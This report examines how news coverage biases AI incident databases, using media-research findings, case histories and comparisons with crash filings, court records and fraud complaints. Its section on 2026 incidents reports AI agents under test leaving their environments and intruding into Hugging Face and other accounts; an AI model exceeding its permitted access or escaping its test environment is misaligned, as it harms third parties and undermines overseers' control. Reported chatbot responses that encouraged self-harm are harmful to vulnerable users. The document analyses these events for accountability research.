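The study also found that a disaster with ten times as many deaths was about ten percentage points more likely to be covered, while one with ten times as many people affected was only three points more likely. Relief officials gave deaths and people affected roughly equal weight. Most people harmed by AI systems are not killed, so a count based on news will tend to understate the harm from systems that do moderate damage to a great many people.

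### Causes of death

Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compares causes of death in the US in 2023 with mentions of those causes in the New York Times, the Washington Post and Fox News. It covers the twelve leading causes plus homicide, drug overdoses and terrorism, and these fifteen causes account for 76% of deaths. Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of the deaths in this group but received 7% of the coverage, while homicide and terrorism received more than half. The New York Times over-represented homicide by a factor of 43 relative to its share of deaths, and terrorism, which killed 16 people, by a factor of over 18,000.

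Heart disease accounted for 29% of the deaths but 2.8% of the coverage in the New York Times, about a tenth of its proportional share. Per death, homicide got roughly 450 times as much coverage as heart disease. One murder can generate dozens of articles, so this ratio doesn't exactly measure how much more likely a homicide is to be reported. The figure for terrorism is even less reliable, because an article can mention terrorism without being about a death in the US that year. But the gap between homicide and heart disease is so wide that these problems can hardly explain all of it.

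As in Madison, the three outlets were much more alike than their politics would suggest. The skew also appears in an earlier comparison, the World Economic Forum's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2019), where violent deaths made up over two-thirds of the coverage in the New York Times and the Guardian but under 3% of US deaths. Our World in Data also cites research in which changes in death rates explained only a tiny fraction of the changes in coverage.

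Public health officials can track deaths from heart disease regardless of news coverage, because doctors fill in death certificates and the government counts them. Most AI harms have no equivalent record.

### The tenth case

Our World in Data attributes the skew to the fact that news has to be new. Nearly 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day, so the headline would be the same every day. AI failures can become familiar in the same way. The tenth lawyer to file a brief full of court cases invented by a chatbot makes a much weaker story than the first.

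Someone monitoring the system needs the later cases of a failure more than the first. The first case shows that the failure can happen, while later cases show how often it happens and whether it is becoming more common. If a monitor catches every case and the cases occur independently, one case in a year gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.03 to 5.6 cases a year for the underlying rate. Ten cases in a year give an interval of 4.8 to 18.4. The top of the interval is about 220 times the bottom after one case, but less than four times the bottom after ten.

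News coverage can also hide the growth of a problem if reporters lose interest as cases accumulate. Suppose reporters are certain to cover the first case of some failure, have a one in two chance of covering the second, a one in three chance of covering the third, and so on. On average, they would cover about 3 of the first 10 cases, 5 of the first 100, and between 7 and 8 of the first 1,000. If the total number of cases doubled every year, they would add only about 0.7 reports a year, so a database of their reports would show a small, stable problem while the harm grew exponentially.

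Real coverage is less regular than this, and the evidence on repetition is mixed. Eisensee and Strömberg looked for "disaster fatigue" but found that the networks were about 7% more likely to cover a disaster if they had covered one of the same type on another continent in the previous three days. McCarthy and colleagues likewise found that heavy coverage of an issue helped related protests into the news. A second similar case may therefore be more likely to make the news if it comes soon after the first. The longer decline is plausible, and Ortiz and colleagues cite psychological research showing that the effect of novelty on attention fades fast. But the disaster and protest studies don't follow one kind of event from its first case to its tenth.

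Repeated cases can become news again when someone gathers them into an article about a pattern. Incident databases handle these composite stories badly.

### Access and money

A reporter also has to learn of an event without using more time or money than the newsroom can spare. Reporters have beats, the subjects and places they check routinely, and their deadlines favour familiar kinds of stories. In Madison, events near the government buildings downtown, where reporters already spent their days, were more likely to be covered than similar events elsewhere. Ortiz and colleagues cite a 1975 study in which the number of civil disorders recorded for a city was strongly correlated with whether a news agency had an office there. News agencies also open offices in cities where more happens, so some of that correlation may reflect real differences in the number of disorders. Ortiz and colleagues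 also report that the New York Times was thirty times more likely to cover a riot in New York City than one elsewhere.

The same pressures probably shape AI news. Few newsrooms can afford an AI specialist, and those specialists are likely to work near the big technology companies or national papers. A general reporter on a local paper may cover a family's wrongly stopped benefits without thinking to ask whether software made the decision. Ortiz and colleagues already described local newspapers in 2005 cutting staff as they came to rely on centralised electronic sources. The number of AI harms that go unreported for this reason is unknown.

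A lawsuit spares reporters much of the work and legal risk of covering a harm. The complaint supplies a named victim, an alleged wrongdoer, a sequence of events and often copies of the conversations, and US law generally protects reporters who describe court filings accurately. The harms that reach the news this way are therefore likely to be those with an identifiable victim, a serious injury and a company rich enough to be worth suing. People who each lost a little, or who never learned that an algorithm was involved, are much less likely to find a lawyer.

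Leaked documents can reveal diffuse harm because a company may have measured effects across millions of users that no single user could see. A leak also gives a newspaper an exclusive. But a leak can happen only if the company studied the problem, wrote down the results and employed someone willing to pass them on. The effect of lawsuits and leaks on which AI harms get into the press is reasonably inferred from how newsrooms work rather than measured.

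The influence of owners and advertisers is harder to establish. Ortiz and colleagues list several works arguing that the media are less likely to cover news that threatens profits or the existing power structure. The Washington data only partly support this. Smith and colleagues expected reports to favour the authorities, but only 27% had any discernible slant, and most of those favoured the demonstrators. But a large proportion of the demonstrations concerned US intervention in Latin America, and the media covered only eight of them. Smith and colleagues suggest that a bias towards business interests may affect which protests reporters ignore more than how they describe the rest, though they had too few reports on such protests to test the idea properly.

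News companies now have direct financial ties to the AI companies they write about. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 over the use of its articles. In 2024 and 2025 the Guardian, the Washington Post and the publishers of the Verge and Wired signed licensing deals with OpenAI. These five outlets are among those that supply most of the AIID's reports.

Editors might be gentler with an AI company that has a deal with their outlet, and harsher with one that is in a lawsuit with it, or more cautious because lawyers review their stories. These effects could change which harms reach the databases, but so far they are only suspected. The dates of the deals are public, so researchers could check whether an outlet's coverage of OpenAI's failures changed after it signed. They could then compare any change with the outlet's coverage of other AI companies and with coverage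 of OpenAI by outlets that had no deal.

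## Case histories of harms that journalism did and did not bring to light

In most well-known cases of AI harm, somebody knew about the harm long before a newspaper reported it. Sometimes that was a victim or a lawyer, and sometimes an employee whose warning had no effect. The delay before the public found out ranges from a few days to several years.

### Dutch childcare benefits

From the mid-2000s until 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered them to repay their childcare benefits, which drove many into debt. From 2013 it chose which claims its staff should check with a self-learning model that used a lack of Dutch citizenship as a risk factor.

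The parents affected by the Dutch childcare benefits scandal knew first, but each saw only their own case. The lawyer Eva González Pérez began to see a pattern in 2014, when the tax authority stopped payments to families who used her husband's childcare agency. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the authority, wrote a memo recommending compensation. Her superiors disregarded it, and parliament learned of it only in 2020. The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families in August 2017. The newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws took up the story in 2018, four years after González Pérez began to see the pattern, while two members of parliament kept questioning ministers. A parliamentary inquiry followed, and the government resigned in January 2021.

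Other channels had therefore already found the harm, but they had not stopped it. The country's highest administrative court had for years upheld the demands for full repayment. Reporters and members of parliament made the practice politically impossible to continue.

The press had also helped to create the problem. In April 2013 the television programme Brandpunt reported that gangs were bringing Bulgarians to the Netherlands to claim benefits, and the government responded to the outcry by tightening fraud checks.

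Much of the early coverage was about officials and stopped payments. Most of what the public learned about how the model worked came from the Dutch data protection authority in 2020 and Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* in 2021. A monitor that collects only articles with AI-related tags, as the OECD's does, would probably have missed many of the first stories.

### The COMPAS risk scores

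COMPAS is a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime, and some US courts consult its scores when setting bail or sentences. In 2014 the US attorney general, Eric Holder, warned that such scores might bring bias into the courts and asked the US Sentencing Commission to study them, but it did not.

Reporters at ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, tested the program instead. For *Machine Bias* (2016), Angwin, Larson and colleagues obtained the risk scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked which of them faced new charges within two years. Among those who did not reoffend, the program had rated 44.9% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants.

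In this case journalists discovered the disparity themselves. A defendant could see at most one score, so no individual complaint would have revealed the disparity. Academics could have requested the same public records, and one of them probably would have eventually.

The company behind COMPAS replied to ProPublica that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for Black and white defendants. Researchers then proved that if two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score generally can't both meet that standard and have equal error rates for each group. ProPublica's finding of unequal error rates started a long argument about what fairness requires that has outlasted interest in COMPAS.

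The legal effect was smaller. Seven weeks after the article, Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled that judges could keep using COMPAS if the reports they received carried written warnings about its limits. The court cited the Broward County analysis, and one of the warnings concerned the scores of minority defendants, so the article may well have influenced the wording. But the court would have ruled without it, because the defendant had begun his appeal long before and the judges had heard the arguments in April, the month before ProPublica published.

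### Chatbots and suicide

An early case became public only through a newspaper. In March 2023 the Belgian daily La Libre published an interview with a woman whose husband had died by suicide after weeks of conversation with a chatbot on the app Chai. The company behind the app added a crisis support message, but little else seems to have changed.

The later American cases came out through lawsuits:

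- A 14-year-old boy in Florida died in February 2024 after long conversations with a character on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented personalities. His mother sued that October, and the New York Times published her account within a day. The delay was eight months.
- A 13-year-old girl in Colorado who had also used Character.AI died in November 2023, three months before the boy. Her parents sued in September 2025, after 22 months.
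- A 16-year-old boy in California died in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued in August, and the Times published a long article the same day. The delay was four months.

The families learned of the conversations when they looked through their children's devices. The companies already had records of the conversations, and the California complaint alleges that OpenAI's software had flagged 377 of the boy's messages for self-harm. Death certificates don't record chatbot use, so official statistics would not have revealed these cases. Lawsuits could reveal them only because the parents had found the messages and lawyers willing to take the cases.

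Both companies responded quickly once the lawsuits were public. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) reports that after the Californian boy's death, OpenAI said it was working to make emergency services easier to reach, connect users with trusted contacts, and strengthen protections for teenagers. The company launched parental controls in September 2025.

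In the same weeks, the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer regulator, demanded information from seven companies, and bereaved parents testified in the Senate. In October California passed a law that requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Later that month Character.AI announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters, citing news reports and questions from regulators. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed to settle with families in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas.

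These cases are the strongest recent evidence that coverage affects what companies and governments do about AI. The conversations were private, the deaths were few compared with the number of risky conversations, and a company cited news coverage as a reason for withdrawing a feature that many of its users wanted. The settlements make the cases harder to learn from, because no trial will test whether the chatbots contributed to these deaths, and the press accounts and complaints will remain the main public record.

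### AI agents that left their test environments

An AI agent is a system that uses tools such as a web browser to carry out a task over many steps, without a person directing each one. In 2026, agents that several companies were testing left the test environments and entered other organisations' computers. The public learned of this mostly from those companies.

The best-known case became public within days. In mid-July Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, detected an intrusion by an AI agent. It published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) the same week, on 16 July. It had also told law enforcement, but didn't know whose model was responsible. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the intrusion during an internal test of their hacking ability. OpenAI's security staff had also noticed the unusual activity, but Hugging Face was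 already containing the intrusion when the two teams made contact.

Reporters amplified these disclosures. The word "unprecedented" in CBS News' *OpenAI says its technology, on its own, carried out "unprecedented" hack* came from OpenAI's statement. Publicity may also have led the companies to disclose more detail. By 29 July, Hugging Face had published a 23-page report and OpenAI had added seven points to its account. Fortune (2026) described heavy pressure on OpenAI to say more, though that pressure came largely from security researchers and industry executives.

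The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had evaluated one of the models involved and found it increasingly able to sustain long hacking operations. Testers can learn from such an evaluation that an incident is possible, but not whether one has happened. OpenAI engaged METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, to assess the models' behaviour, and METR published its findings in August.

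Some of the intrusions would probably have stayed secret without OpenAI's own review. On 28 July the company reported that its models had also got into four accounts on four other services, and had only read two of them. It promised to notify the services. Hugging Face employs security specialists who could reconstruct an attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, but the owner of a single account might never notice an intruder who only looked at it. OpenAI made another disclosure in late September, which the Associated Press called the latest in a string of incidents in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites in misbehavior disclosure* (2026). Google, Meta and Anthropic had also disclosed similar incidents.

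Three days later, The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) revealed that two employees had emailed executives months before the attack, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. No company had disclosed these warnings. Executives replied that testing had to move quickly so that the models could come out on time. The employees told the paper that OpenAI added no safeguards in response.

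The article also included accounts from outside security researchers, who had found flaws in OpenAI's systems and said that the company at first disregarded their reports. The newspaper gave them a second channel after reporting directly to the company had failed. According to a Chinese summary by 杨 (2026), *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company takes every safety report seriously, has internal channels for concerns, and acts promptly when researchers report flaws.

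In November, Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) traced the first warnings to an earlier date. Five people told the agency that staff had raised concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Those earlier concerns were about outsiders stealing the company's technology rather than models getting out. Neither article shows that heeding the warnings would have prevented the July attack, but both show that people inside the company had doubts about its security that its incident reports did not mention. A court or a public inquiry could have demanded the emails, though probably much later.

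The Times article can't have caused OpenAI's main changes, because they came before it. In July the company tightened its infrastructure controls, even though this slowed research. 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), a summary published within a day of the article, says that OpenAI had already paused training of its most advanced models and cancelled the release of one, GPT-6.1 Astra.

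### What follows an incident

Since 2023, the editors of the AI Incident Database (AIID) have tagged reports in which a developer or deployer responds to an incident. *From Incidents to Insights*, by Richards, Benn and Zilka, examined the 163 reports that had this tag in March 2025, which covered 48 of the database's 962 incidents. Only five were official statements that the responsible organisation had volunteered. The rest quoted a spokesperson's answer to a reporter or regulator, or described what victims, parents and legislators did. (The paper gives the total number of reports as 64 in one place, but its figure of 97% for the remainder fits 163.)

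Incidents with an obvious culprit were no more likely to have a tagged response. One organisation had both built and deployed the system in 45% of all incidents, but in only a third of those with responses. Incidents in which nobody could identify the builder or the deployer made up 9.4% of all incidents and 29% of those with responses. Most of them involved deepfakes.

The researchers suggest that people demanded action from schools and lawmakers because they had no company to hold responsible. That is plausible, but 29% of 48 is only about 14 incidents. The tagging also began just as deepfakes were becoming common, which may have favoured them.

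The order of events is unusually clear in one of those incidents. In the summer of 2023, students at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, circulated fake nude images of their classmates. The school learned of it in October. A parent wrote to the other parents, and a group of them documented the school's response and demanded that it do more. Police investigated but recovered no images. British outlets reported the story only after the local council had acknowledged it. One of the girls then lobbied in Washington with her mother, New Jersey promised a new law, and two members of Congress reintroduced a federal bill. The campaign began with the parent's letter but needed the press to reach lawmakers.

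The victim's standing also seems to affect the response. Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay posted racist messages to users in 2016, but it opened a formal investigation within a month when one of its automated polls embarrassed the Guardian in 2023. Two cases are thin evidence, as the researchers acknowledge, and a newspaper is an unusual victim. Among the incidents involving government use of AI, they found only one relevant response, from the Detroit police, who changed their rules on face recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit.

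Popchanovska and colleagues cover far more incidents in less depth. They took 9,705 entries from the AIID, the AIAAIC Repository and the OECD's AIM, with one news article for each, and used a language model to extract every response the article reported. The model found at least one response in 6,902 entries (71%). Most of the gap between 71% and the five official statements in the other study arises because Popchanovska and colleagues also count arrests, lawsuits, promises and remarks to reporters.

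The model then sorted the responses into 32 types. The table gives the share of classified entries with at least one response in each group, as a range across the three databases.

| Response | Share of entries |
|---|---|
| Action by courts, police, regulators or lawmakers | 33.5–44.6% |
| Investigation of the incident | 30.1–42.8% |
| Restricting or withdrawing the system | 19.5–25.2% |
| Compensation or limits on sales | 12.6–15.8% |
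| Denial or avoidance | 3.3–4.4% |

These figures reflect what reporters could see. Lawsuits are public, but retraining a model usually isn't, and reporters rarely write about a company's silence. The low figure for denial is therefore almost certainly an underestimate. The study also counts announced reforms the same as completed ones and doesn't test whether any of the responses reduced harm.

### Whether coverage causes reform

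When a reform follows a news story, the press may not have caused it, because the story often begins with a lawsuit or inquiry that could have produced the reform by itself. Roughly a quarter to a third of the taxonomy's 9,705 entries mention a lawsuit or official investigation. Each entry rests on a single article, usually the first one linked to it, so these actions had generally begun by the time the article appeared. This is a loose estimate, since an earlier story may have prompted some of the actions and others are only plans, but coverage and official action clearly often coincide.

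The individual cases differ in how much was already happening before the main coverage.

| Case | Already under way | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch benefits | Parents' appeals, ombudsman's report | Inquiry, compensation, government's resignation |
| COMPAS | Appeal in Wisconsin | Written warnings for judges |
| Character.AI | Lawsuit, some safety hires | Limits on teenagers, settlements |
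| ChatGPT | Lawsuit | Parental controls |
| Westfield deepfakes | Parents' campaign | Promised state law, renewed federal bill |
| OpenAI's agents | Disclosures by both companies | Reporting on earlier staff warnings |
| CNET's AI articles | No known legal action | Corrections, a pause |
| Meta's chatbot rules | No known legal action | Deleted passages, Senate inquiry |

For the Character.AI entry, Popchanovska and colleagues give as an example of a response the company's statement, after the Florida lawsuit, that it had hired a head of trust and safety and a head of content policy. According to the company's announcement, it had made those hires over the previous six months. They came before both the lawsuit and the coverage, although a reader of the database would naturally assume they came afterward.

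The last two rows are better evidence that press coverage had an effect, because there was no lawsuit that could also have contributed to the outcome. In January 2023 reporters found that the technology site CNET had been publishing error-filled articles written by AI. CNET eventually corrected more than half of them, and its parent company paused the practice. By February, though, CNET was reportedly preparing to use the tool again.

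In August 2025 Reuters obtained internal Meta guidelines that allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta deleted those passages after Reuters sent it questions but before the article came out, and a senator opened an inquiry the day after publication. The timing strongly suggests that the reporting caused Meta's change.

The lawsuits and the articles about the chatbot deaths are much harder to separate. They appeared within a day of each other, which suggests that the families' lawyers had briefed reporters in advance. Publicity was part of the legal strategy. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents and pay damages without press coverage, but a Senate hearing depends far more on public attention, so coverage probably explains more of the political response than of the settlements.

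A stronger test would apply Eisensee and Strömberg's method to similar lawsuits against AI companies, some filed on quiet news days and others on busy ones. Lawyers who want publicity choose their filing dates, so the test would have to use competing news that nobody could have predicted.

Some reforms and penalties do not require press coverage. When lawyers in New York filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, the judge demanded copies of the cases and later fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. A Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$812 after the airline's chatbot misdescribed its refund policy. In both disputes, someone with a direct interest had checked the output, and a court or tribunal was available to hear the matter.

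### Independence and access

The case for journalism is good even if coverage causes fewer reforms than it seems to. Reporters don't work for the companies they cover, and people who would never file a complaint with a regulator will sometimes talk to them. The OpenAI employees had already raised their concerns inside the company, which had not authorised them to speak publicly. The Belgian widow had no lawsuit and went to a newspaper. Company disclosure worked quickly in July 2026, but the breached firm had published first, and OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet for long once investigators were tracing the attack.

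Journalists' independence is limited, for example, by the licensing deals and lawsuits between some newspapers and OpenAI. Access to affected people helps only when they know what affected them. The Dutch parents could tell a reporter that their benefits had stopped, but not that a model had picked out their claims.

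## Press records checked against independent counts

Some AI harms are recorded even when no reporter covers them. Robotaxi companies in the US have to report their crashes, judges explain in writing why they rejected a brief, and fraud victims complain to the FBI. Comparing these records with the news-based databases gives a rough idea of how much the databases miss and whether their trends match those in the harms themselves. The independent records also have gaps, so these comparisons rarely show exactly what share of harms the databases capture.

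### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues attempted one of the hardest comparisons. They asked how often each year a chatbot encourages suicide or self-harm, or fails to discourage it, in conversations where US users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The AI Incident Database (AIID) had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. After cleaning, the OECD's monitor, the AIM, had one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025.

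No public source counts these conversations, so the researchers estimated them in four steps:

1. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024, 300 million a year later and 850 million in December 2025. The researchers filled in the missing months with straight lines and took 18% of users to be in the US.
2. They scaled this up by ChatGPT's share of web traffic to the main chatbots, which fell from about 75% to 60%. That gives 34 million weekly US users of all chatbots at the start of 2024 and 243 million at the end of 2025.
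3. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), around 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applied to every week of both years, this gives about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, which is the exposure.
4. They assumed that the chatbot responded badly in 60% of these conversations until July 2025, in 20% during August and September, after OpenAI released GPT-5, and in 8% from October, after an update. This gives 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

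| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID entries | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
| Individual cases among them | 2 | 6 | × 3 |
| Individual cases in the AIM | 1 | 3 | × 3 |
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harmful share of conversations | 0.60 | 0.33 | × 0.55 |

(The paper prints the fraction behind the last figure upside down, as 3/1.7, but the result is right.)

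Based on the proxy figures, the number of harmful chatbot conversations grew by about two-thirds in 2025, while the risk in each conversation fell by almost half. Someone who looked only at the database entries would conclude that chatbots became far more dangerous that year.

The individual cases in the databases are mostly deaths, injuries and the lawsuits that followed, while the estimate counts conversations, very few of which can have ended in a death. Dividing twelve by 4 million therefore doesn't give the share of cases that reached the press. Nobody knows how many deaths a chatbot contributed to in either year. That number could have risen even as the average conversation became safer, for instance if the remaining failures were concentrated among the most vulnerable users.

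The estimate also depends on some large assumptions. It applies a percentage that OpenAI published in October 2025 to all of 2024 and 2025. The other assumptions are that Americans resemble ChatGPT's users worldwide, that users of other chatbots resemble ChatGPT's users, and that each affected user has one relevant conversation a week. Character.AI, which had 28 million monthly users in 2024 and 45 million in 2025, is popular with teenagers and could easily have a different rate.

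The assumption about bad responses matters most. The rate of 0.60 for 2024 is the 60% from step 4, and the 0.33 for 2025 is the traffic-weighted average of 60%, 20% and 8%. The fall in the harm rate therefore comes from an assumption about the models. OpenAI tested the models on conversations it had picked because they were likely to go wrong, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. The real numbers of harmful conversations are probably well below the estimates of 2.4 million and 4 million.

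If the tests exaggerate failures by the same factor for every model, the ratio of 0.55 still holds. But OpenAI's measurements differ on how much the models improved. The assumed shares imply that bad responses fell by 87% between GPT-4o and the October version of GPT-5, while clinicians who compared answers from the same two models found a 52% fall. About a third of 2025's conversations took place in October through December, so if the clinicians are right and nothing improved before October, the rate for 2025 was about 80% of the rate for 2024.

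The direction is therefore more believable than the size, though Mengesha and colleagues are cautious even about the direction. They give a weight of 59% to the rate falling as exposure grows, 10% to it rising and 32% to no verdict. These weights come from their rough estimates of the error margins, and the calculation treats errors in harm and exposure as independent even though the researchers calculated harm from exposure.

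### Crash reports from self-driving cars

The data on self-driving cars are much better. Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies named in its Standing General Order to report crashes in which an automated driving system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the impact. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), has been in force since June 2025. Companies have five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, hits a pedestrian or cyclist, sets off an airbag or leads to a tow. They report less serious crashes monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or in certain other circumstances. A company that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

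Robotaxis record their own crashes, so the operator normally learns of them without the press. But NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency's guide to the data, explains that when a private car with a driver-assistance system crashes, the manufacturer may find out only if the owner gets in touch. The order also treats a media report as notice of a crash, so a newspaper article can oblige a company to file. For driver assistance, at least, the filings are therefore not fully independent of the news.

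Booth wrote in TIME that autonomous vehicles were among the prominent subjects of incident reports before 2023. Reports of people misusing AI have grown eightfold since 2022, and the OECD also finds that some themes now get a smaller share of coverage, so the share about self-driving cars has very probably shrunk.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reduces 3,773 filings to 2,450 separate crashes on public roads with the automation engaged. These crashes rose from about 20 a month between mid-2021 and the end of 2024 (828 in total) to about 81 a month between January 2025 and August 2026 (1,622 in total), despite the new damage threshold.

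The cars also drove much further. Mengesha and colleagues count 537 crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, and estimate that the total distance rose from 57 million miles to 187 million. On those figures, the rate fell from 9.4 crashes per million miles to 5.4. The cars' share of news shrank even though the number of crashes rose. The cars may have become safer, but their shrinking share of news isn't good evidence of that, because the share depends on how many stories there are about deepfakes and chatbots.

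Even this fall in the crash rate is uncertain, because the June 2025 order changed what companies file. Besides adding the damage threshold, it dropped the rule that several companies had to report the same crash. Duplicates had been common. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024 described only 977 incidents. Mengesha and colleagues list duplicate reports as a limitation but don't describe removing them. If the 2024 figure contained the same proportion of duplicates and the 2025 figure none, the rate in both years would be about 5.4 crashes per million miles. That is an extreme case, since the old rules applied for almost half of 2025, but the change in reporting rules could still account for much of the improvement.

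The mileage is uncertain as well. NHTSA doesn't require companies to report it, and Waymo, the largest operator, is the only one that publishes it in useful detail. Even Waymo's crash rate depends on the distance assumed. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) combines the federal filings with the company's mileage milestones and gives a range of 4.8 to 6.3 reported crashes per million miles. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that the other companies' filings are useful for spotting incidents but can't show whose cars are riskier.

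Teoh and colleagues, who work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, made a firmer comparison with human drivers. They read the description of every incident and first removed about a quarter, such as those in which a person was driving or the arm of a parking gate came down on the car. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported 22% of the remaining 736 to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had in the same places. Smart Cities Dive reports the two rates as 1.28 and 4.06 crashes per million miles.

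Newspapers lose little by ignoring most of the other 78%, so a coverage rate calculated from the raw filings would exaggerate what the press misses. Coverage of the most serious crashes is probably close to complete. Teoh and colleagues in effect used the press to check the regulator's data. They found no deaths in the filings for the period they studied, and assumed that no company had failed to report one because a fatal crash would have attracted so much media attention.

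The press seems to misrepresent the typical crash. In the two best-known cases, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018 and a Cruise robotaxi dragged one along the road. Each led to the end of the company's programme. Jang finds that in the more serious rear-end crashes in the federal data, automated cars hit another vehicle from behind about once for every eight times they were hit. For human drivers, the two are equally common.

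Companies write the filings, which creates a different bias. In 512 crashes the form named a police agency, but in 237 of these the written description never mentioned the police. Jang also had a language model read the descriptions and decide which vehicle had struck the other. The recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model recognised only seven of them. Jang attributes this to how operators describe the crashes.

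### Fabricated citations and fraud complaints

Damien Charlotin, a research fellow at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a list of court decisions around the world that deal with material invented by AI, usually citations of cases that don't exist. The list had 1,398 decisions by early May 2026. The AIID had 1,460 incidents of every kind that spring, about 800 of them added since May 2024. Even if each of those 800 had covered a different decision on Charlotin's list, the AIID would have missed several hundred. Most of the 800 were about something else, so it must have missed far more.

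The list also shows that decisions kept increasing after the story stopped being new. Vaquill AI's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), from a company that sells legal software, counts the US decisions in the list that involve a lawyer. There were 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025, and 361 in 2026 by 10 October. In an article for Maryland's bar association, Langham (2026) says fake citations went from a shocking anomaly in 2023 to a recurring problem. A record built on novelty would tend to hide this kind of growth. But it is unknown how many of the decisions made the news, so the list can't show how fast reporters lost interest.

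The count suggests that the news leaves out people who represent themselves. Of 1,492 US entries in October 2026, only 587 had a lawyer as a party, according to Vaquill AI (2026). Most of the rest seem to concern people who represented themselves, and many of them received only a warning. A fined lawyer makes a better story than a borrower who used a chatbot because lawyers were too expensive, so someone who relied on the news could easily think the problem was mainly careless professionals.

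Court records are also selective. Charlotin includes a case only if the court addressed the AI material in more than a passing reference, and notes that the true number of fake citations is necessarily larger. A fake citation goes unrecorded if both the judge and the other side miss it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research in which specialised legal search tools made things up 17% to 33% of the time, so many errors could go unnoticed. Judges have also become more alert. A federal appeals court cited Charlotin's list in February 2026, and part of the rise in recorded cases since 2024 must come from courts that now check.

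Mengesha and colleagues compare the AIID's coverage of fraud with complaints to the FBI. The database had 21 entries for 2025 on investment scams that used deepfakes against people in the US. The FBI received about 4,400 complaints of investment fraud that mentioned AI, with losses of $632 million. Older research found that only 4.8% of fraud victims complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a US consumer organisation. If that rate still holds, 4,400 complaints would mean about 92,000 victims, or over 4,000 for every database entry.

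But one entry can describe a scam with many victims. Using their software, the researchers estimated that the 21 entries involved between 23 and 970,166 victims. That range is so wide that the database could have captured almost none of the victims or even overcounted them.

### Whether a stable bias cancels out

When Mengesha and colleagues compare two periods, they rely on stable biases cancelling out. For a count of recorded cases, the argument rests on this equation:

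*recorded in year 2 ÷ recorded in year 1 = (harm in year 2 ÷ harm in year 1) × (reporting probability in year 2 ÷ reporting probability in year 1)*

If the reporting probability stays the same, the last term is 1 and drops out. Some errors in the proxy estimates also cancel. If the true share of users with suicidal conversations was 0.30% in both years rather than 0.15%, exposure and harm would both double in each year, and the ratio would still be 0.55.

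If the reporting probability changes, the count can rise while the harm falls, or fall while it rises. Suppose 1,000 people suffer some harm one year and 800 the next, but greater press interest raises the reporting probability from 1% to 2%. The count then rises from 10 to 16, although the number of people harmed has fallen by a fifth.

By this equation, a rising count means that harm has risen only if the reporting probability grew by a smaller factor than the count did. For the harm rate to have risen, the probability must have grown by less than the growth factor of the count divided by that of exposure. AIID entries on chatbots and self-harm rose sixfold while exposure tripled, so if the reporting probability doubled, the rate did not rise. Individual cases tripled, as exposure did, so any increase in their reporting probability would mean that the rate had fallen.

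The share of such cases that became public almost certainly increased. After a year of publicity about the lawsuits, a family that lost a child in late 2025 was much more likely than one in early 2024 to look for chatbot conversations on the child's phone and to find a lawyer who would take the case. The publicity probably brought out older cases too, such as that of the girl in Colorado.

Chance adds to the problem when the counts are this small. With two individual cases in one year and six in the next, the 95% confidence interval for the change in the underlying number runs from a fall of almost half to a thirtyfold rise.

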